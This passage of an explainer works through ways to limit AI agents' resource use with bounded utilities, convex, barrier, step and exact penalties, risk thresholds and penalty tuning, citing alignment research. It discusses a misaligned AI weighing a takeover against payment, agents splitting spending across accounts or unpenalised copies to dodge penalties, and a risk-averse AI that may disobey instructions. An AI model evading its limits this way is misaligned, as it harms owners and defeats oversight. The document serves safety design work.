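A bound on utility doesn't restrain an agent that isn't penalized for using resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, illustrated this with a scene from a Disney film. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it pours in water until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick can't be certain, because its cameras may be faulty or its memory wrong. Another bucket always makes success slightly more likely and carries no penalty, so the broomstick keeps pouring.

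According to *Mild optimization* (an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment), an AI will use up all the energy in the universe if it can always find a slightly better plan by using a tiny bit more energy. So an easily reached maximum doesn't by itself limit how much energy the AI uses.

A small penalty per bucket stops the broomstick. Suppose the chance that the cauldron isn't full is 1%, and each extra bucket cuts it tenfold. If the penalty is 0.00001 per bucket, the broomstick pours another bucket only if it adds more than that to expected utility.

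| Extra bucket | Chance of failure afterwards | Gain at a stake of 1 | Gain at a stake of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.009 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.001% | **0.00009** | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.0001% | 0.000009 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.00001% | 0.0000009 | 0.0009 |
| 6 | 0.000001% | 0.00000009 | **0.00009** |
| 7 | 0.0000001% | 0.000000009 | 0.000009 |

At a stake of 1, the third bucket is the last one worth pouring. A stake 1,000 times larger buys only three more.

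The broomstick stops so early because each bucket removes most of the remaining doubt. If the doubt is mostly about a faulty camera, more water may help much less. Suppose n extra buckets cut the chance of failure only to 1%/(n + 1). The broomstick then pours 31 extra buckets at a stake of 1 and 999 at a stake of 1,000. At a stake of 1, it never plans to pour more than 1,000 extra buckets, however slowly the doubt shrinks, because it can gain at most another 0.01 and each bucket carries a penalty of 0.00001. At a stake of 1,000, the limit is a million.

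Yudkowsky suggested a rule with no penalty, which lets the broomstick carry out any plan that is at least 95% likely to fill the cauldron. The objection on Arbital is that rules of this kind don't exclude extreme plans, since a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes. The broomstick could therefore still flood the workshop, though it would no longer have to.

### Many tasks, copies and years

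The $500 limit applies to one task worth at most 1 unit. An agent that adds up utility over many tasks has a much larger stake, because the total grows with the number of tasks even though the utility of each is bounded. Suppose it expects a million repair jobs, each worth 1 unit, and a $1 million workshop would raise its chance of success on each by one percentage point. For a single job, the workshop adds 0.01 units, far less than the penalty of 2,000 units. Over all million jobs, it adds 10,000 units, which exceeds the penalty, so the agent builds the workshop.

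Time has the same effect. The street lamp's designers let it earn utility for only five years, so an asteroid defence could add less than 0.0002 units. If the lamp earned one unit a night for a billion years, with the same bound on each night, a one-in-ten-million chance of losing the lamp at the start would mean an expected loss of about 36,500 units.

A designer could bound the total instead. For example, the utility of n finished jobs could be 1 − e^(−n/100), which never exceeds 1. At λ = 0.002, the agent would pay about $5 to be sure of finishing its first job. After 500 jobs, it would pay about three cents for the next one. A household whose dishwasher breaks down that late gets much worse service than the first household, although its dishwasher matters just as much. This is an everyday version of Beckstead and Thomas's problem with remote galaxies.

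It is usually better to give the agent a separate objective for each job and end that objective when the job is over. The agent then has no reason to buy a workshop for later jobs. Its total spending still grows with the number of jobs, and a large bill that is unlikely on any one job becomes likely over many. If each of 100 jobs has an independent 1% chance of costing $40,000, the chance of at least one such bill is 63%.

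Copies raise the total in the same way. A thousand copies working on a thousand jobs can have an expected cost of up to $500,000, even if each stays within its limit. If an agent can start copies whose spending doesn't count towards its own penalty, it can pass its costs on to them. Armstrong and Levinstein saw a similar danger with impact, since many AIs might together change the world a great deal even if none did so alone. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but called this a patch and wanted a proof that no further problems remained.

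### Agents that are risk-averse about resources

Recent work on risk-averse AI applies a bound to the resources an agent acquires. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) worry about an AI with goals its developers never intended that might try to take over the world. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their quantity and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success. Humans would have to offer it more than half the universe for it to prefer cooperation.

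Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend training AIs to have, at least roughly, the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α (alpha) sets how quickly extra dollars lose their value. With α = 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63 units, $394 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth at most 1. A 51% chance of receiving $394 is therefore slightly better than a 50% chance of ruling the universe. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about ten cents a day is worth $394 to it.

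This function is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Concavity alone would not bound the stake. The logarithm of wealth is also concave but has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can still outweigh any fixed penalty.

Both raising and lowering α can make cooperation harder to buy. At 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of a $394 payment to a 99% chance of stealing $10. At 0.1, it prefers to steal the $10, because $10 is worth 0.63 units and the payment can't be worth more than 1. At 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral when $1,000 is at stake, and its price for cooperating rises to about $3.94 million. Thornley and MacAskill think even this could be affordable for a very capable AI.

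Because the function applies to total wealth, it avoids the problem of adding up many separately bounded tasks. Many risk-averse agents would choose a sure $40 over one coin flip for $100, but would choose a thousand flips over a sure $40,000 because good and bad luck tend to even out. An agent with this utility function would take the sure money in both cases. At α = 0.01, it values one flip at $38 and a thousand independent flips at $38,000.

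But the function has no lower bound. For an agent with no money, going $500 into debt lowers utility by about 147, while no gain can raise it by more than 1. The agent would refuse a bet with a 99% chance of winning the universe and a 1% chance of losing $500. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that such an AI might disobey instructions that slightly raise the risk of something it regards as a catastrophe. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare without constraints.

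AI models don't become risk-averse simply by becoming more capable. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a fixed number of tokens (units of payment in a game) and an even chance of 20 tokens or none, which is worth 10 on average. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, and the newer GPT-5.1 valued it at about 9.3. Across a wider range of tests, the newest models mostly maximised expected value, and their choices depended little on what the prizes were. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it was more cautious and more sensitive to context. But gambles this small can't show whether a model's utility has a bound, since even Thornley and MacAskill's AI with α = 0.000001 would look risk-neutral in them.

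Training can make models more risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character with α = 0.01 and trained four open models to behave as if they were always given the description. They compared these models with ones trained directly on sample answers to multiple-choice gambles. When the questions took a different form, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on answers. However, these were the best of twelve versions, and direct training did as well or better on two Gemma models. When given no options to choose from, models trained on sample answers often put their whole budget on the gamble. As a side effect, character training strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

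Nobody can safely test whether such training would hold when an AI has a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but they admit that a huge gap would remain between those prizes and the stakes of a takeover. They report early experiments in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes.

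Even if the training works, it may not limit what an agent spends on someone else's behalf. Dhoot and colleagues' character is cautious only with its own resources, and follows the user's attitude to risk with the user's money. A household agent with this character could turn down the universe for itself and still spend $10,000 of its owner's money on a dishwasher part, if its objective didn't count that spending as a cost.

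## Choosing the shape of the penalty

Bounding the stake limits what an agent can gain. A designer can also change what the agent loses by spending resources, because the penalty doesn't have to be linear. It can get steeper as spending rises, or change abruptly at a limit. The main way to compare these shapes is by how much the agent's spending grows with the stake.

### Convex penalties

Suppose an agent gathers measurements for a map, and has to spend four times as much to double the map's value. The map is then worth V√c, where c is spending in dollars and V is the value of the first dollar's worth of measurements. V rises in proportion to the stake. With a penalty of λc^p, the agent maximises

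V√c − λc^p

The penalty is linear at p = 1 and convex at any higher p. One more dollar adds V/(2√c) to the map's value and pλc^(p−1) to the penalty. The agent spends until these are equal:

V/(2√c) = pλc^(p−1)

c^(p−½) = V/(2pλ)

c* = (V/(2pλ))^(1/(p−½))

At p = 1 the exponent is 2, so a tenfold increase in the stake multiplies spending by 100. At p = 2 it multiplies spending by about 4.6, and at p = 4 by about 1.9. In the table, λ is 1, 0.02 and 0.000016 for the three penalties, so that each agent spends $25 when V is 10.

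| V | Linear (p = 1) | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 | $5 | $13 |
| 10 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| 100 | $2,500 | $116 | $48 |
| 1,000 | $250,000 | $539 | $93 |
| 10,000 | $25 million | $2,500 | $180 |

A convex penalty slows the growth of spending but doesn't stop it. Even at p = 4, the agent spends $1 million once V reaches about 10¹⁷, and an unbounded utility function gives some outcomes a higher value than that.

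The top row shows a side effect of convex penalties. They are very low on the first few dollars, so on a trivial task the agent at p = 4 spends about fifty times as much as the agent with the linear penalty. Adding a small linear term prevents this.

For an all-or-nothing task, the highest acceptable cost is (V/λ)^(1/p), the c at which the penalty λc^p equals the stake V. At λ = 1, the linear penalty let the agent buy the $10,000 machine at any stake above 10,000. With a penalty of 0.02c², the agent buys it only when success is worth more than 2 million. This higher threshold is useful if the agent tends to exaggerate the stake, but bad for a hospital that really needs the machine.

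A convex penalty also discourages gambles on cost. Under a linear penalty, a certain $400 bill and a 1% chance of a $40,000 bill have the same expected penalty. Under a penalty of 0.02c², the certain bill has a penalty of 3,200 units and the gamble has an expected penalty of 320,000. This roughly suits a household with $12,000 in savings, since a $40,000 bill could bankrupt it. For a large company, each additional dollar spent matters about as much as the one before, so a convex penalty would make its agent refuse large purchases that the company would want.

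### Splitting the bill

An agent can escape most of a convex penalty by dividing its spending among several accounts. At p = 2, spending 100 units from one account incurs a penalty of 100² × λ, or 10,000λ. Spending 10 units from each of ten accounts incurs 10 × 10² × λ, or 1,000λ. In general, splitting the spending equally among n accounts divides the penalty by n^(p−1), so at p = 4 ten accounts divide it by 1,000. Splitting therefore helps the agent more as p rises, and doesn't help at all when the penalty is linear (p = 1).

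If new accounts are free, the agent can bring the penalty as close to zero as it likes. Suppose instead that each account costs it 2 units of utility to open, in delay or paperwork, and that the penalty within an account is 0.02c². With s dollars in each account, the total loss per dollar is

2/s + 0.02s

which is lowest at s = 10, where it is 0.4. The agent can then spend any large sum in batches of $10 and lose 0.4 units per dollar. It has turned the convex penalty back into a linear one with λ = 0.4, and a tenfold stake again multiplies its spending by 100.

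"Account" here means whatever the designer applies the curve to. If the formula squares each day's spending, the agent can spread a purchase over a month. If it squares the spending on each subtask, the agent can define more subtasks. An agent that can start helper agents with their own penalties can divide the spending among them. Separate curves for money, electricity and computing time have a similar weakness, since the agent can spread its use across all three.

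The remedy is to apply the penalty curve to the total purchased. Ten purchases of 10 units then incur penalties of 100λ, 300λ, 500λ and so on up to 1,900λ, which add up to 10,000λ, the same penalty as for one purchase of 100 units.

For this to work, the agent has to know how many resources it has already used, which it can't tell from its present situation alone. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) adds a running total, called the stock, to the information on which the agent bases each action. Resources used by helpers have to count toward the same total, or the agent can still split its resource use among them.

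The designer also has to decide when the spending total resets to zero. If it never does, an agent with a penalty of 0.02c² that has spent $500 loses about 20 units on its next dollar, however urgent the new task. If it resets every month, the agent has a reason to put off a large purchase until the next month begins. A sensible choice is to reset it when the owner's budget resets.

Penalizing total spending also improves how the agent divides money between tasks. If each task has its own penalty of 0.02c², an agent making one map with V = 10 and another with V = 1,000 spends $25 and $539. The last dollar adds about 1 unit of value to the first map and about 21 to the second, so the owner would do better if some of the $25 went to the second map. With a single penalty on the total, the next dollar adds the same penalty whichever map it goes to, so the agent shifts money to the map where it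 adds more value.

### Barrier penalties

A barrier penalty rises to infinity at a limit B. The usual form is logarithmic:

−μ log(B − c)

where log is the natural logarithm and μ sets how far from the limit the penalty starts to matter. The agent making the map now maximises V√c + μ log(B − c). It spends until V/(2√c) = μ/(B − c), which leaves a gap of

B − c = 2μ√c / V

With B = 100 and μ = 1, the agent stops about 2 units short of the limit when V is 10, and about 0.02 units short when V is 1,000. A larger stake brings the agent closer to the limit but never past it.

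The infinite barrier is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. The penalty rises by only 8.5 units between spending nothing and spending $99.98. Nearly all of the barrier's height is in the last fraction of a cent before the limit, which the agent never has to spend.

Whether the agent overruns therefore depends on measurement error. Suppose its records miss a 50-cent bank fee. At V = 10, the agent believes it has spent $98.02 but has actually spent $98.52. At V = 1,000, it believes it has spent $99.98 but has actually spent $100.48. A designer can prevent this overrun by setting B below the true limit by at least the largest likely error. This works at any stake if the designer estimates the error correctly.

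A logarithmic barrier also fails when a late bill pushes spending over the limit. Mathematicians devised barriers for numerical searches, in which a program can test a point beyond the limit and then go back. An agent with a $100 limit can't take back a purchase when an unexpected customs charge brings the total to $103. The formula then requires the logarithm of −3, which has no real value, so the designer has to define the penalty for overruns separately.

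### Step penalties

A step penalty is a fixed loss K that the agent incurs once, when its spending passes B. It suits cases where the owner's loss also jumps at B, as with a bank's overdraft fee.

Suppose the mapping agent has a linear penalty with λ = 1 and also loses K if it spends more than $100. For V above 20, it would spend more than $100 if there were no step. Stopping at $100 gives it 10V − 100. If it goes on, its best choice is to spend V²/4 dollars, which gives it V²/4 before the step penalty. The agent crosses the limit when the difference exceeds K:

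(V/2 − 10)² > K

With K = 2,500, the agent spends $100 at every V from 20 to 120. Just above 120, its spending jumps to $3,600. As with the $10,000 machine, tests at lower stakes would not reveal the jump.

Once the agent has incurred the loss, the step no longer restrains it. Suppose V is 100 and a mistaken delivery charge brings its spending to $101. It loses the 2,500 units whatever it does next, so it may as well spend the $2,500 it would have spent with no step, which turns a $1 overrun into a $2,400 one. A penalty that kept rising steeply beyond the step would remove this incentive.

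### Exact penalties and the shadow price

An exact penalty is zero up to the limit and then rises in a straight line:

ρ × max(0, c − B)

Here ρ (rho) is the penalty for each unit of overrun. Whether it holds the agent at the limit depends on what another unit of spending would achieve. If a hard cap holds spending at B, the best map the agent can make is worth V√B. Raising the cap by one unit adds about

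V/(2√B)

to that value. This is the shadow price of the cap, the gain in the best achievable result from relaxing the limit by one unit. With B = 100, it is V/20. If ρ is higher than the shadow price, the first dollar past the limit loses more than it gains, and each later dollar gains less still. The agent then spends exactly $100, as it would under the cap. The penalty is called exact because a finite ρ is enough to reproduce the capped result.

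But the shadow price is proportional to V. With ρ = 10, the limit holds until V reaches 200. At V = 1,000, the shadow price is 50, and the agent spends $2,500. An exact penalty with a fixed ρ subtracts the same amount of utility for each dollar spent above $100, so a large enough stake outweighs it.

The shadow price can also mislead when progress comes in jumps. Suppose only a $10,000 machine would help, and the limit is $100. Raising the limit to $101 achieves nothing, so the shadow price is zero. Yet the agent will buy the machine if the stake exceeds 9,900ρ. For tasks like this, ρ has to exceed the extra value per dollar of overrun for every plan that breaks the limit, however far over it goes.

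Designers often prefer a smooth penalty, such as k × max(0, c − B)², because a sharp corner can cause trouble for methods that search for the best plan. The smooth penalty has no slope at the limit, so the first cent of overrun adds almost no penalty and the agent always exceeds the limit. Near a limit of 100, the overrun is about V/(40k). Doubling k halves the overrun, but no finite k eliminates it.

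The table compares these penalties for the mapping agent with a limit of $100. The step penalty includes the linear penalty with λ = 1, while each of the others is applied by itself.

| Penalty | V = 10 | V = 100 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier: −log(100 − c) | $98.02 | $99.80 | $99.98 |
| Step: c, plus 2,500 if c > 100 | $25 | $100 | $250,000 |
| Exact: 10 × max(0, c − 100) | $100 | $100 | $2,500 |
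| Squared excess: max(0, c − 100)² | $100.25 | $102.47 | $122.58 |

With a squared penalty, the agent overruns the limit at every stake but never by much, because the penalty's slope rises with the overrun. With an exact penalty, the agent keeps to the limit until the stakes get too large, then overruns it badly. Adding the two penalties combines their strengths. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, do something similar in training. They note that fixed penalties need careful tuning, and often have to be large, because otherwise the agent is either too cautious or keeps violating the limit. Their method adds a squared penalty on the excess to a penalty whose weight adjusts during training. The squared term is zero whenever the agent keeps to the limit, so it speeds up recovery from an overrun without changing which solution is best.

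Penalising only the excess also matters when costs vary from run to run. Suppose an agent with a $100 budget spends nothing in half its runs and $200 in the other half. Its average linear penalty is the same as that of an agent that spends $100 every time. An exact penalty on each run's excess gives the first agent an average penalty of 50ρ and the second none. Moghimi and Ávila Pires criticise the standard training framework because it limits only average cost and so permits rare, very large overruns. In one of their tests, an agent with a limit only on its average cost sometimes used more than twice its budget.

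### Infinite penalties and lexical priority

If every overrun has a utility of minus infinity, no finite stake can outweigh the penalty. This works if the agent always knows how much of the resource a plan will use. If the agent is uncertain, every plan with any chance of an overrun has an expected utility of minus infinity.

Philosophers met this problem in moral theories with absolute prohibitions, such as a rule never to kill an innocent person whatever the benefit. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor choosing among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but can each trigger a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if a death counts as minus infinity, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory permits any of them.

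An agent with an infinite penalty for exceeding its budget has the same problem. Any supplier might add an unexpected charge, so every plan to buy a part scores minus infinity and the agent can't rank them. If doing nothing has no chance of an overrun, the agent does nothing. If a forgotten subscription might push the account over the limit anyway, doing nothing also scores minus infinity. In standard computer arithmetic, multiplying a zero chance of an overrun by an infinite penalty gives "not a number", so a program that doesn't handle this case may fail to score the only safe plan.

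Lexical priority avoids the ties. The agent prefers the plan with the lower chance of an overrun, and compares expected utility from the task only when those chances are equal, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Under this rule, the doctor chooses the third drug.

However, two plans almost never have exactly equal chances of an overrun. Suppose one supplier has a 95% chance of sending the right part and another has a 5% chance, but the second's chance of overcharging is lower by one in a billion. The agent chooses the second supplier. If cancelling the household's bank card made an overrun even less likely, the agent would cancel the card and buy nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this approach implausibly fanatical, because it minimises the chance of a violation no matter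 what else is lost. Smith's example is a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Since the drive might kill someone, the agent must leave the friend in pain, and the same would hold for any number of friends.

### Allowing a small chance of an overrun

The obvious fix is to tolerate some risk. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) sets out three policies for someone who holds that an act is absolutely wrong. Forbidding any chance of the act rules out nearly everything, including all criminal punishment, since any defendant might be innocent. Forbidding only violations that are certain to occur rules out almost nothing, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining policy is to set a threshold, such as never accepting more than a 1% chance of a violation.

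A threshold has the same weakness as a convex penalty, because an agent can split a large risk into small ones. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, made the point with two skiers, each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. (This is Michael Smith, writing with Frank Jackson.) A marksman can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier who would cause it. His moral theory allows him to shoot deliberate killers, but never someone who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 6% chance of being unaware, and the threshold is 10%. He may shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one of them is unaware is

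1 − 0.94² = 11.6%

so he may not shoot both. If he judges each shot separately, he may shoot both with two bullets but not with a single bullet that passes through them. In the same way, an agent with a 1% threshold could place two orders that each have a 0.6% chance of breaking the budget, but could not combine them into one order.

Applying a convex penalty to the total stopped an agent from reducing it by splitting, but a limit on total risk works less well. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, they will still almost certainly punish somebody innocent, so a limit on total risk would forbid the whole system. If jurors count only the risks from their own past trials, one jury may need to be 95% sure of guilt and another 99%. Likewise, an agent with a lifetime limit on risk would have to stop buying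 parts after enough low-risk purchases, while a new copy could continue.

David Enoch and two colleagues suggested a separate threshold for each person at risk. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 6% chance of wrongful death. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who has a threshold of 10% and can end a war in several ways. He could shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. No inhabitant faces more than a 10% risk, so under this rule the soldier should destroy a city rather than shoot the man. An agent with a separate threshold for each customer's budget could similarly prefer a plan certain to empty one of ten accounts, chosen at random.

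Thresholds also seem arbitrary, since it is hard to say why 1% is acceptable and 1.1% is not. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold. He imagines having tickets to a game and a vague memory of promising to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise has a value of plus infinity, and breaking one has a value of minus infinity. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Anyone who prefers better outcomes then has no reason to choose the game.

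This argument gives little help with budgets, because it assumes that keeping the promise is infinitely good, and staying within a budget isn't. Say a safe plan is worth 5, and a risky plan is worth 20 if it stays within budget and minus infinity if it overruns. Only the risky plan can reach 20, so the argument doesn't rule it out unless an overrun is certain. A 50% threshold would also be far too high for most budgets.

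An agent could ignore very unlikely outcomes when it ranks plans, instead of allowing risks up to a threshold. Smith develops this idea from Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), and finds that it too can fail when one outcome is split into several less likely ones. Suppose an agent hands someone a random pill from a pile of ten million, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and ignores any outcome less likely than one in five million. The chance of handing over a poisoned pill is one in a million, so the agent counts it. But if the agent lists each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, and the agent ignores them all. An agent could likewise dismiss a large overrun by listing every possible amount separately.

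Smith proposes that the agent ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation, rather than merely improbable ones. Drawing a particular pill at random needs no special explanation, so the agent can't dismiss the poisoned pills by treating each as a separate outcome. A crash on a short drive with a sober driver and sound brakes would need a special explanation, so the agent may ignore it. The proposal blocks the splitting, but someone would have to tell the agent how abnormal each possible bill is. It also forbids handing over a pill when only one in ten million is poisoned.

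Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the problem with thresholds is general. If a rule judges each act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, and permits some risks but forbids others, then permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one. The rule can therefore permit every act in a series but forbid an equivalent single act. He argues that some absolute rules avoid this problem by comparing each act with its alternatives.

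### A finite penalty larger than the stake

Huemer's solution is to give up infinite weights. If breaking a rule for certain counts as a loss of W, a chance p of breaking it counts as a loss of p × W. With a penalty of 20 units for each overrun, an order with a 0.6% chance of an overrun counts as a loss of 0.12 units, and two such orders count as a loss of 0.24 whether the agent places them together or separately.

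A finite penalty can still rule out deliberate overruns if the stake is bounded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which saving lives is worth at most 100 units in total and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. On this theory, no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10% of doing so.

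For an agent whose task utility lies between 0 and 1, a step penalty of 20 has the same effect. The agent never chooses an action it is certain will cause an overrun, because it would lose 20 units to gain at most 1. If doing nothing carries no risk of an overrun, the agent accepts at most a 5% chance of one, and it accepts a risk that high only when the task is worth nearly 1. Raising the penalty to 200 lowers that limit to 0.5%. The designer still has to choose a number, but can base it on how harmful an overrun would be compared with failing at the task.

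Like the $500 limit on expected cost, the 5% limit on the chance of an overrun relies on the agent's own estimates. If the agent underestimates that chance, a steeper penalty beyond the spending limit at least gives it a reason to keep the overrun small.

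## Setting the scale for tasks of different value

With a penalty of 0.01 units per dollar spent, an agent will pay up to $100 for a task worth 1 unit and up to $1 million for one worth 10,000. A designer who wants the agent to be willing to pay up to $500 for every task needs a different penalty for each task value.

| Stake V | Highest acceptable cost at λ = 0.01 | λ that makes it $500 |
|---|---|---|
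| 1 | $100 | 0.002 |
| 100 | $10,000 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | $1 million | 20 |

A designer can set these resource penalties in several ways. Some methods take only a few minutes but require the designer to know what each task is worth. Others require less knowledge but many trials, and the agent may use too many resources in some of those trials.

### Rescaling the rewards

The easiest method is to divide each task's reward by its maximum, so that full success is always worth 1, and to charge 0.002 per dollar on every task. The designer has to know the best outcome of each task, and a wrong figure can greatly distort how much the agent will spend. Suppose a repair is normally worth 100 units, but the designer allows for a freak outcome worth 10,000 and divides by that. An ordinary success is then worth 0.01, and the agent will pay at most $5 for it. If the designer overlooks the freak outcome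 and divides by 100, the agent will pay up to $50,000 to get it. Capping the rescaled rewards at 1 prevents this overspending.

Rescaling also hides which tasks matter more. An agent that has time for only one job and compares rescaled values would value the dishwasher and the dialysis machine equally. It therefore needs the original values to choose between jobs, and should use the rescaled ones only to decide how many resources to use on the job it has chosen.

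In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, a program can do the rescaling during training. Each training step changes the agent a little, partly towards more reward and partly towards smaller penalties. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, introduced a method that rescales the second change to the size of the first, so that a penalty weight of 1 always gives reward and penalties equal influence. They tested it on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards, with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Training went very differently at the three scales without the rescaling, but was nearly identical with it.

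The units of cost matter as much as the units of reward. An experiment in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reduced the cost of falling into a hole, and the agent then needed a larger penalty coefficient to behave as safely as before.

### Choosing a budget for each task

A designer can instead leave the rewards alone, choose a budget B for each task, and set

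λ = V/B

If B is the same for every task, this is rescaling under another name, because

Vu − (V/B)c = V × (u − c/B)

and the V in front doesn't change which plan is best. On a task where spending c gives a chance of success of 1 − e^(−c/τ), the agent used to spend τ ln(V/λτ). With λ = V/B, that becomes τ ln(B/τ), which no longer contains V. With τ = $10 and B = $500, the agent spends $39 whether the task is worth 1 unit or a million.

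Setting a separate penalty rate for each task keeps large stakes from outweighing the penalty, but it also keeps the agent from spending more on more valuable tasks. Suppose a $1,000 plan would raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points on the task worth 10,000. The plan adds 5,000 units, but at λ = 20 its penalty is 20,000, so the agent rejects it. On the task worth 1, the agent spends $400 to raise its chance of success by 90 points, since that adds 0.9 units for a penalty of 0.8. A single rate of 0.01 would reverse both decisions, and if the values are right, the owner would be better off. Separate rates make sense mainly when the designer doesn't trust the values, or when the owner can't afford a large bill however valuable the task.

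As a compromise, the budget can grow more slowly than the stake. With B = 50√V dollars, the tasks worth 1, 100 and 10,000 get budgets of $50, $500 and $5,000, and prices of 0.02, 0.2 and 2. A hundredfold increase in the stake raises the highest acceptable cost tenfold.

Setting the penalty requires an estimate of V, the task's value. If the designer values a task at 100 units but the agent's objective assigns it 10,000, a penalty per dollar meant to limit spending to $500 will allow $50,000.

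### Relaxing a severe penalty in small steps

A designer who can't estimate V can start with a penalty so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it in steps until the agent does something useful. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on limiting an AI's impact, calls this safe in principle. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that a single step might take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. TurnTrout's essay on Frank, an AI that fetches pink objects, gives a condition under which small enough steps can't cause that jump.

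Frank's exchange rate R is 1/λ, so lowering the price raises R. TurnTrout calls a set of plans α-buffered if no catastrophic plan can become best until R is at least 1 + α times the value by which a reasonable plan has become best. With utilities between 0 and 1, his Theorem 11 guarantees this when

(cost of the cheapest catastrophe / cost of the dearest reasonable plan) × (utility gap) ≥ 1 + α

The utility gap is the difference between the best and worst reasonable plans. In his example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the gap is 0.3. The left-hand side is 3, so the buffer is 2.

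Suppose reasonable plans cost up to $500 and anything above $5,000 counts as a catastrophe. Let λ be the utility penalty per dollar. The best reasonable plan beats a free plan that is 0.3 worse, and so only just reasonable, once 500λ is below 0.3, or λ is below 0.0006. Plans worse than the free one lose at even higher values of λ. A catastrophe can add at most 1 unit of utility for a penalty of at least 5,000λ, so it can't beat doing nothing until λ falls below 0.0002. Between these two values, the agent gets the job done and no catastrophe is best. The values differ by a factor of three, so a designer who halves λ each time can't skip the range, but one who divides it by ten might go from 0.001 to 0.0001 and miss it.

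If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of at least 0.4, a sharper version of the theorem raises the factor from 3 to 4.5. That plan already achieves 0.4 for at most $500. A catastrophe can add at most 0.6 units of utility, and it costs at least $4,500 more.

To apply the theorem, the designer needs a lower limit on the penalty for a catastrophe, an upper limit on the penalty for a reasonable plan, and an idea of how much utility the reasonable plans offer. TurnTrout admits that these estimates will be informal. The designer doesn't need a list of all the plans, or to know how much the agent overvalues the catastrophic ones.

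He also warns about the first step. The buffer is a ratio, so it doesn't guarantee that the starting penalty is high enough. A designer might start at R = 1 because it looks cautious. If the accounts record costs in dollars, the penalty is 1 per dollar, which is very safe here. If they record costs in units of $10,000, the penalty is 0.0001 per dollar, which is already too low to be safe. TurnTrout suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time. If a paperclip costs one cent, this would take over 160,000 steps to reach the useful range. Because the range spans a factor of three, doubling R each time is also safe and reaches it in 18 steps.

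The guarantee holds only for the stake at which the designer tuned the penalty, because raising the stake has the same effect as lowering the penalty. If the designer stops at a penalty of 0.0006 and the next task is worth more than three times as much as the one used for tuning, a catastrophe may become the best plan. A buffer of 2 is therefore far too small for tasks whose values range from 1 to 10,000, and the designer needs to tune the penalty separately for each kind of task.

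TurnTrout also assumes a measure that gives every catastrophe a high impact, and the amount of money spent is not such a measure. For example, an agent could save $200 by dumping chemicals in a river, which is a catastrophic plan that costs very little. Adjusting the penalty on spending therefore protects only against large bills.

### Adjusting the price after each round

The designer can also let the price follow the agent's spending. After each round of jobs, a program applies the multiplier update:

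λ_new = max(0, λ + η(C − B))

C is the average spending in that round, B is the budget, and η (eta) sets how strongly the penalty rate reacts. The rate rises after overspending and falls after underspending. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the rate from going negative, which would reward the agent for spending. The name comes from "Lagrange multiplier", the mathematical term for this kind of rate.

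The mapping agent, whose map is worth V√c, spends (V/2λ)² dollars under a linear penalty. With V = 100, a budget of $500, η = 0.002 and a starting price of 2, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Price | Spending | Over or under budget | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | $625.00 | +$125.00 | 2.250 |
| 2 | 2.250 | $493.83 | −$6.17 | 2.238 |
| 3 | 2.238 | $499.30 | −$0.70 | 2.236 |

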